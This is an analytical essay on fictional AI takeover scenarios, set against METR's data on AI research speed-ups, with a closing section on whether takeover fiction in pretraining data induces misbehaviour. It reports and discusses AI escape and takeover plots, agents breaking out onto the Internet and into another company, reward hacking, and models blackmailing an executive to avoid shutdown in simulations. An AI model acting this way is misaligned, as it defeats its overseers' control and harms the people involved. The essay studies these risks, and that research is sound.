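We could infer little about ALICE even from a perfectly measured horizon. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's job, because METR bases its timings on what a new hire or freelancer would need and uses tasks whose answers computers can check automatically. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. A steady doubling also differs from what happens at DeepMind in the story, where the rate of progress keeps rising. In March 2025, METR tested for this kind of acceleration by fitting several curves to the models released since 2019. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular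 intervals, fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

METR's newest update appeared on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the work to AI research itself in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

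Choosing what to study is probably the part of research that would take longest to automate. Browning admits that some of DeepMind's work needed "genuine insight", but he never explains how its AI acquired any. If choosing what to study takes even 5% of a project's time and people still do it, the project can go at most 20 times faster.

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measured trend already overstates what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

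### The pace inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR published a higher figure on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the underlying estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of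 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI had caused most of the speedup and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not.

The estimate depends on METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

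Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

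A factor of 1.9 corresponds to f = 47% in the simple formula, close to DeepMind's 50% in the ALICE story. The story reaches that point seven months after QStar-2 starts working. If OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, is the nearest real equivalent of QStar-2, Anthropic took about 25 months, or three and a half times as long. At the same ratio, the fifty-fold speed-up that the story reaches in December would arrive around December 2027. But a single matching point is weak evidence about the rest of the curve, particularly when the remaining work is what AI does worst.

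Employees report much bigger gains. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true and the company as a whole moved only twice as fast, people's own work would account for about 55% of the time research takes. The other 45% would be things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments, so even infinitely productive staff could make the company only 2.2 times as fast. But METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, so the employees more likely overestimate their gains. The Decoder describes a similar gap at Anthropic in coding, where engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024 but the real gain in productivity was unclear.

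### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI research can go twice as fast without leading to the runaway progress in the stories, which requires each improvement in AI to produce a bigger one. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would need to be. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

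Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, or how much more efficient training methods become for a given increase in research effort. They put this at 1, because effort and efficiency had each been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much a gain in efficiency adds to the index, which is about 6.5 points when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient. The third is how much each additional point of AI ability adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. For the product to reach 1, each point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

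They then made a generous estimate of the actual figure. Anthropic's engineers had said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. Spread evenly, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On these numbers, each point gained leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point after that. The gains keep shrinking toward zero and total about 2.3 points, including the first.

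The gap between 9% and 15% isn't large, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. The productivity that employees reported to METR had doubled within a few months, as they moved from Mythos 5 to a newer internal model. Five points at 15% each would double productivity, so if the newer model scores fewer than five points higher, the self-reported gains pass the 15% threshold. Self-reports are poor evidence, and an engineer's productivity is only part of a laboratory's research effort, but a calculation that depends on self-reports cannot offer much reassurance.

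*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is how many further improvements each improvement causes, and the threshold is 1. In this model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody sees progress accelerate. So neither Anthropic's doubled pace nor an ordinary pace would prove whether the loop sustains itself.

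Experts had expected a smaller speed-up. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ALICE's hundredfold speed-up is far beyond these forecasts, but the latest evidence suggests they were too low.

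### Why the plots need speed

People and institutions respond at their own pace, whatever AI is doing. OpenAI took 55 days to find out that its agents had got onto the Internet, almost eight times as long as the week in the Clippy story. Those 55 days would be enough for seven and a half years of research at DeepMind's fifty-fold pace, but less than four months of research at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

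The value of a lead also depends on the speed of research. If everyone is moving twice as fast as before, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace. At fifty times the old pace, the same lead equals 25 years of progress. The simple formula also leaves out the loss of oversight, since the people who do the last 1% of the research are also the last people in a position to notice that something is wrong.

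When people have time to respond, they sometimes use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. In the ALICE story, opposition to superintelligence reaches a record high only after the escape. METR's work at Anthropic is a small example of early warning, though it is unclear how well companies will respond to such warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

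### The same stories at a tenth of the speed

If the AI in each story acted at a tenth of its speed while the people kept their pace, the Clippy story would end before the AI escaped. HQU goes from its first idea of itself to its escape in a few hours of one night. At a tenth of the speed it would need a day or more, but the run ends the following afternoon.

If Clippy escaped anyway, Clippy2 would take three or four weeks to train, instead of the two or three days it takes in the original. Some operators start cutting off parts of the Internet after six days, so they would have weeks to find the other infected machines and fix the Linux flaw. LevAIthan's managers would have time to finish their second audit before the drones arrived. Clippy's best option would be to hide, and the story would then be about whether a single stolen copy can stay hidden and pay for its computing.

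ALICE's year would stretch to ten years, and the escape would come at the end of 2033. DeepMind would need about three years and four months to get from automating half its research to the speed it reaches in December. The United States would hold three presidential elections during the plot, and the dozens of developers who obtained the stolen weights would have years to catch up. If DeepMind still built ALICE, its rivals would probably have systems almost as capable, some of them used for defence. Competition would still push companies to take risks, though, and nothing in the story suggests that they would use the extra time to find out what goals their models have.

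U3 would need twenty years, until 2045, which would make some of its plan more believable. Scientists thought mirror life was 10 to 30 years away. If U3's hidden bases began with a thousandth of the surviving governments' industry, they could catch up by doubling every two years, which is still much faster than the world economy grows but no longer absurd. But U3 would have to hide its goals for two decades while its company kept replacing it with newer models, and researchers would have that time to learn to read its thinking.

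## Whether the stories serve as arguments

A takeover story can convince readers that a takeover is possible, help them picture one more clearly, or lead them to think one is more likely. One coherent example is enough to show that something is possible. Raising an estimate of how likely it is takes more, because the reader needs a reason to think that the plot resembles what would really happen. Most of the critics are arguing about whether the stories provide that reason.

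### What the writers claimed

Gwern claimed very little for *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. The note at the top describes it as a story that "may help stretch your imagination" and make the machine learning of 2022 look unfamiliar, and gives no probability for any of the events. Mukobi also presented the ALICE story as an exercise in imagination, mostly for himself.

The LessWrong curator who featured Gwern's story liked that it was fiction and hoped that anything resembling it would stay fiction. The curator who featured Mukobi's story said that fiction can sharpen predictions, which comes closer to claiming that a story should change someone's estimates.

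Some readers drew more from Gwern's story than he had claimed for it. Under the LessWrong copy of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, one commenter valued concrete examples of near futures that plausibly end in devastation, because they help build intuition. Another felt something like "mild existential terror" at the number of links and thought each one led to a clear example of feasibility. The links don't support the jumps between the story's steps, so this reader was probably more convinced than the evidence justified.

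The word "plausible", which Hutchins and Turchin both used in their titles, adds to the confusion. Commenters under Gwern's story meant very different things by it. When the user habryka called a charge against Gwern plausible, Rob Bensinger was astonished, because he takes the word to mean a probability of at least about 10%. habryka thought the charge was around 1% likely and meant only that it was a fine hypothesis to think about. Several others, including native English speakers, used the word habryka's way. Two people can therefore agree that a takeover story is plausible while their probability estimates differ by a factor of ten.

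### Detail and the number of routes

Gwern's plot needs at least seven things to go Clippy's way. HQU has to make its sudden jump in ability, start acting as Clippy, and escape without anyone noticing. Clippy then has to steal the money, find the Linux flaw, train its successor over the Internet, and get past LevAIthan. Suppose a reader gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole plot is the product of the seven,

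0.8^7 ≈ 0.21,

or 21%. Many of the commenters who complained about particular steps would have put them far below 80%. At 50% each, the plot has a probability of less than 1%.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, though it often makes it feel more convincing. Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim that it implies. For example, "an AI takes over the world" must be at least as probable as "an AI takes over the world after stealing cryptocurrency", because the second is only one way the first could happen.

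The usual reply is that a takeover doesn't have to happen Gwern's way. If there are five independent routes and each has only a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. This doesn't conflict with the 21%, which is the probability of one exact plot. Someone who shows that no cryptocurrency would use floating-point proofs has refuted a sentence of Gwern's story and has barely touched the general case for worrying about a takeover.

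The weak point of the reply is its assumption that the routes are independent. If five routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 25% if no two can both succeed, but only 5% if they all succeed or fail together. The routes in these stories overlap a good deal, because each requires an AI with harmful aims and a big enough lead over everyone else.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI will ever exist. A route with a 5% overall chance of success must then work half the time if the AI exists. Five such routes would give the AI a 97% chance of success (1 − 0.5^5), making the overall probability of a takeover 9.7%. Fifty more routes could not raise it above 10%. Additional routes therefore soon add little to the estimate, which depends almost entirely on the premises that all the routes share.

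### Invented events as evidence

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against arguing from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), more than fourteen years before Gwern wrote his story. People who heard Yudkowsky mention advanced AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He wrote that, although they didn't believe the films were prophecies, they treated the events as if they had happened on another planet much like Earth, and wondered whether history would repeat itself.

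His main objection is that a novelist has to settle every detail, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several possibilities or admit to not knowing. He made the point with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. The reader of a story receives dozens of the author's choices under one short label, as though they were a single claim.

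Yudkowsky also thought that when a question has very many possible answers, the hard part is finding the few that deserve attention. He measured this in bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. He called the capsules of *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about one in 10^30. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, and five more bits bring them to eight to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing, and somebody who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has not provided it.

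The forum stories work better as arguments than the films do, because their writers and readers had debated theft of compute, self-improvement and deception for years before anyone wrote stories about them. Those debates support the general outline of the stories, but not details such as ALICE's digital cults or the mayonnaise.

Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* seven months after this essay. Although this seems inconsistent, he gave the story an explicit moral, which readers can judge without believing in the aliens. He also allowed that an author's choices may be related to the author's best forecast. On that view, Gwern's story is evidence of what a well-read person thought possible in 2022 and deserves about as much weight as Gwern's opinion would have in an ordinary essay.

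The existence of a convincing takeover story is also weak evidence that a takeover is feasible, because good writers can make many false things convincing. Suppose the chance that somebody on the forums produces a version that survives criticism is 90% if a takeover is feasible and 60% if it isn't. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that a takeover was feasible should then move only to about 14% after seeing such a version. If many capable people had tried and every version had collapsed, the same reader should drop to less than 3%. Writing concrete stories is therefore a better way to discover that an idea doesn't hold together than to confirm it. For this purpose, the AI Impacts workshop, where participants attacked each other's stories, is more useful than a single finished piece.

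The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan goes further than Yudkowsky and traces the whole fear of extinction by AI to people who read fiction too literally. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) begins with *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a society destroys 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and take over. Butler later said he meant the episode as an example of the misuse of analogy, but in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel when he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", if it was docile enough, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

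Heffernan concludes that the AI industry has long offered fiction where it should have offered scientific evidence. She sees the fear of rogue machines as a way for people in the industry to avoid facing the environmental and social damage their companies do.

An idea that comes from a novel isn't false for that reason. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* after giving his own reasons, chiefly that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good's remark about the last invention also makes sense to people who don't read novels. The charge of borrowing from fiction doesn't fit Gwern very well either, since most of his references are to technical work.

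Heffernan's own use of fiction suggests a better way to read these stories. She admires Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* because it exposes the logic of people who want cheap labour and call it progress. Gwern's MoogleBook, a satire of careless companies, works the same way and has held up better than HQU's reasoning about itself.

### The charge that nothing could refute them

Yudkowsky has since used fiction at much greater length. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his non-fiction book with his colleague Nate Soares, is a story about an AI named Sable. In a book like this, an author can defend the story's premises in other chapters, while the author of a forum story usually has to rely on links and comments.

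The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, think the other chapters fail to do this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who wrote the InstructGPT-N story.) In the chapter that explains why an AI would have harmful aims, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two alien creatures and more than 1,400 about an invented company and its AI, and found effectively no empirical research. They have a stake in the answer because, as they note at the start, critics say their own work will destroy the world.

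Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to the claim that an AI's friendliness tells us little about its motives. They give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Nothing seen so far could count against the theory if friendly behaviour never does.

The comparison relies on our knowledge that almost no coworkers poison anybody. We have no similar record for AI systems that could win a fight with humanity. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay added that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, so for now the case for it has to rest on logic. The same reader complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss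 it as artificial. A LessWrong writer has pointed out that the charge of untestability applies to optimists as well as pessimists, since if their theories predict the same thing until the day of a takeover, both are equally untestable until then.

Some of the dispute is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns, whereas training adjusts every weight in the model directly. They expect an AI to match what it was trained for much more closely than people match what evolution selected for.

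Peter Barnett's story contains the best available reply to this, though he wrote it three years earlier. Training can adjust every weight, but it does so in response to the model's answers, and a procedure with a hidden aim can give the same answers as one without. In that case, only a general preference for simple procedures can lead training to favor one over the other. The story serves as an argument here because it gives a specific case that the general claim has to account for, but it does not show that training would produce the dishonest procedure.

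The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get one try, because solutions that worked on weak systems have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between weak and strong. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which is very hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and in which people can find and fix faults. As evidence, they cite how much easier models became to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

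OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives some support to each side. Its first repairs failed the day after it restarted the tests. It eventually contained the agents, but they had hardly tried to hide. An AI like U3 would not give its developers such an obvious series of faults to fix.

Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the most plausible risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months later, was reward hacking on a scale few people expected. They were right about the kind of failure, but a reader who took "reward hacking" to mean a chatbot cheating on coding tests would have been badly unprepared for 700 agents breaking into another company. Gwern's story might have helped that reader more.

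### Premises the plots take for granted

The three main plots share at least two premises, that an AI acquires harmful goals and that it gets far ahead of everyone else. If such premises matter more than the number of routes to takeover, a story is only as good an argument as its case for them.

Gwern argues that an AI could come to have a harmful goal, though in his story this happens through HQU's faulty reasoning. Mukobi doesn't explain what causes the AI's harmful goal. Clymer's plot would go much the same way whatever U3's goals were. The behavior of real systems has so far given evidence only for a weaker premise, since the July agents seem to have been pursuing a good score rather than control for its own sake.

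One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought that both sides spent too long on whether an AI's preferences would be "alien". The reader argued that a single person with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous, because that person's wishes would differ from other people's and would probably be selfish. If that is right, the stories don't need an AI with alien preferences, because one with quite ordinary ambitions would be dangerous if nobody could stop it.

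That proviso depends on the lead. In Gwern's story, the lead comes from a lucky training run, and nobody else seems to have had similar luck. In Mukobi's story, DeepMind has dozens of competitors with similar agents, and Browning doesn't explain why none of them is close behind by December.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an AI that was on people's side. He expects the extra work of building one to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that an AI planning a takeover would need years to build factories and other physical things, which makes a six-month delay look manageable.

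They disagree partly because they assume different speeds. Davidson's confidence is reasonable at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, but it would be hard to share at the fifty-fold pace DeepMind has in the ALICE story.

A hostile AI might not need a lead over its rivals if they were hostile too. Lukas Finnveden expected several such systems to cooperate against humanity and share what they gained. GideonF thought one of them might instead side with people against the others, perhaps in return for 80% of the resources humanity could ever use. Thane Ruthenis doubted that people could enforce or even verify such a deal.

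A story makes a stronger assumption if it requires every leading AI system to have a harmful goal. If five companies each had an independent 50% chance of building a hostile AI, the chance that all five did would be only about 3%. The commenter abramdemski thought the chances would be far from independent, since companies train their models with similar methods on similar data. Similar training would tend to lead to the same mistakes.

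### Whether defenders would stand still

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin questioned a third premise, that the leading AI grows enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He pointed out that in *AI 2027*, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. In mid-2030 the story's AI silently infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin couldn't see why a civilisation with such medicine would be as easy to infect as ours.

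His arithmetic for airborne disease uses R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. He guessed that better air in buildings could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together they would divide R0 by 18. Estimates of R0 for measles, among the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18, so measles would barely spread, if at all. A disease with an R0 of 36 would still spread, since each patient would infect two others. The calculation also assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them.

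He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He expects security to favour defenders in the long run, because once everyone has good bug-finding AI, programmers can run it before they release their software. He admitted that he is more optimistic than most experts. His evidence includes a falling trend in bug rates, but the trend comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled, so it is weak support. To counter persuasion, he proposed that everyone have a personal AI that is loyal to its owner and points out manipulation.

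Buterin thought that a good chance of failure might be enough to deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. If an AI has 90% of what it wants and would lose everything if an attack failed, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. Deterrence would do little against an AI like ALICE, which has almost nothing and may soon be replaced.

In the thread that Kokotajlo started, commenters mostly asked who would build the defences. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, nobody finds out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal personal AIs to hand out. abramdemski added that the group of AIs planning the takeover would also make the inventions, and could fail to produce anything that might stop it.

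Davidson suggested that a company could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, that would be a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to action. He compared the staff to the public, which has plenty of good ideas for limiting OpenAI's power, sees the company ignore most of them, and can't agree that this proves bad intentions. Finnveden thought that a company's staff, if they all insisted on defensive work, would have much more influence over its AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different. The AI's position therefore depends on most of the staff trusting it.

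U3's story fits these replies closely, since U3 would handle any defence its company paid for. Buterin also excluded two weapons from his medical argument, one of them mirror life, which U3 uses. He thought mirror life could not produce a sudden, clean victory and that it was easier to see how to defend against it. The scientists who warned about mirror life were much less hopeful about defences.

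His criticism is more damaging to the ALICE story, where Browning mentions nobody using the many rival agents for defence. The passivity of Clippy's opponents needs less explanation, because the attack takes only a week, and OpenAI took much longer than that to recognise its own agents. People can be passive for a week by accident, but a plot that lasts for years has to explain why they don't act. In Clymer's story, they stay passive because they trust U3.

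Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's piece, expected people to be slow to build defences even without a traitor among them. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. This is only one example, but defences do tend to arrive after the harm. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the neat massacre in *AI 2027*, and attributed some of the neatness to the need to keep the scenario short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim.

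### AI 2027 and its grading

Kokotajlo also asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with about a page on early defensive work, a page on where events diverge, and one to three pages on how the hostile AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems, such as explaining who would build the protective tools before the leading AI was strong enough to interfere. This is a fair use of a story in an argument, because a writer who has to give dates and names can't assume that defences will be ready in time without saying who builds them and when.

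*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes dated claims that readers can check as the dates arrive, including superhuman AI by 2027, cures for cancer and ageing by January 2029, and tiny killer drones from 2029. Mukobi also gave a year for his story, and it passed without an escape. Gwern set his story in "20XX", so readers can't check it this way.

Kokotajlo has a good record with this kind of writing. His imagined history of the years to 2026, posted in 2021, anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step in words, and the practice of spending more compute while a model is answering. *Five Things* (July 2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, called the predictions for 2026 in *AI 2027* "scarily prescient", but this is one admirer's opinion and includes no count of hits and misses. A proper grading would need a list of claims fixed in advance, a rule for partial successes, and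 a baseline, such as the predictions a reader would have made by assuming that existing trends would continue.

The speed of progress predicted in *AI 2027* can be roughly checked. Buterin noted in July 2025 that most of its critics doubted this speed. The length of task that AI could do alone had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would go from the one-hour tasks of early 2025 to a human career's worth of work, about 80,000 hours, in the mid-2030s, after a little over 16 doublings. METR's later figures imply a doubling time of less than four months, which would bring AI to the same point around 2030. METR's measurements of the longest tasks are uncertain, but the critics who expected the seven-month rate to continue have so far been less accurate than *AI 2027*.

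If a story is right about the speed of AI progress, that is little evidence that its ending is right. One LessWrong writer compared people who expect disaster from AI to people who warn that a fire will kill a dog. If the fire grows, they have predicted better than everyone who said it would go out, but no better than those who agreed it would grow and thought the dog would survive. Buterin belongs to the latter group, since he accepted the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but disputed the deaths.

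## Whether takeover stories in training data change how models behave

Takeover stories may also change how AI models behave. Language models learn from text on the web, very probably including LessWrong. If that text contains many AIs that lie, escape and turn on their makers, a model might learn that AIs behave this way and do the same. In Gwern's story, an AI called HQU goes wrong after reading about Clippy, and by 2025 researchers were asking whether something similar could happen to real systems.

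In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models is more likely to adopt bad goals. Such texts might also help it get around security and monitoring. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a large company to try the best ones. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

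### From predicting a character to playing one

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, including what characters in stories will do. It does not yet have a consistent character of its own. In post-training, developers reward it for answering as a helpful assistant, but how it behaves as that assistant may depend partly on what it learned about AIs in pretraining.

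Post-training covers only some of the situations a model will meet, and in the others the model may fall back on expectations from pretraining. For example, an AI agent that finds an email about its own replacement is in a situation more common in science fiction than in ordinary chats. HQU has to estimate the reward from a takeover and draw conclusions about its own identity, whereas a model that falls back on pretraining only has to continue a familiar story.

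A model might also learn from plain statements about AI. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set said that Claude constantly hacked rewards, and the other said that it never did. Claude hacked more after training on the first set. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary, and nearly all of the effect disappeared after post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

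### Adding and removing texts about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*, training several models from scratch and varying only the texts about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. A second was trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. Other models were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

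The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. They based one question on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose whether its own successor would be loyal to the developers or to the model. The invented documents covered the topics of 2,671 questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new topics. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

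| Texts about AI in training | Topics the documents covered | New topics | Covered topics, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI texts removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

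The filtered model's results suggest that ordinary talk about AI makes models somewhat worse. The effect of adding text about bad AIs throughout training is harder to interpret, because 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% rate at which a model would choose the bad action by guessing. The late additions had a much clearer effect, although they contained only about a tenth as much invented text.

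Post-training reduced the harm but did not always remove it. Models that got the bad examples late still chose the bad action 42% or 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that got them throughout chose it only 21% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that already knows it well. This seems possible, but they trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance. They also tested the models with a quiz, and an agent with tools may behave differently.

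The best time to add texts is also unclear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them near the end of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding them from the start worked better. In that work, examples added only late did not improve the model's answers to moral dilemmas about AI risk.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has come closest to blaming fiction for a model's behaviour. Its *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulations in which AI agents worked for invented companies. In one, the agent learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, at rates of up to 96%. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

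In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) considered three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour in simulations. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or gaps in safety training might have left Claude to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They favoured the third explanation. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, while the simulations gave Claude tools and something to lose. Claude also misbehaved more in one simulation when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it had partly stepped out of its trained character.

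They wrote that Claude "most likely" got its expectations of other AIs from science fiction. In a public statement on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The statement began with "We believe", which the headlines left out. In October, the online magazine Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

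Most of the evidence for the explanation comes from testing a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its reasons. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted the blackmail test. Adding the stories to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), with an emphasis on positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

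This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, since a remedy can work without addressing the cause. A direct test would compare models pretrained with and without science fiction, but Kutasov and colleagues worked with models that had already finished pretraining. One of their best remedies contained no stories. It consisted of 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, and it worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble the evaluation.

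Later models' near-perfect scores are also hard to interpret. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. Models that came after the test was published may have had descriptions of it in their pretraining data.

### Stories without any AI in them

Stories that are not about AI can also have these effects. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

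Models also learned more from characters that resembled them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which characters who were told not to do something talked about bees if they were helpful and crows if they were dismissive. They swapped the animals in a second run. Kimi-K2.6 picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%.

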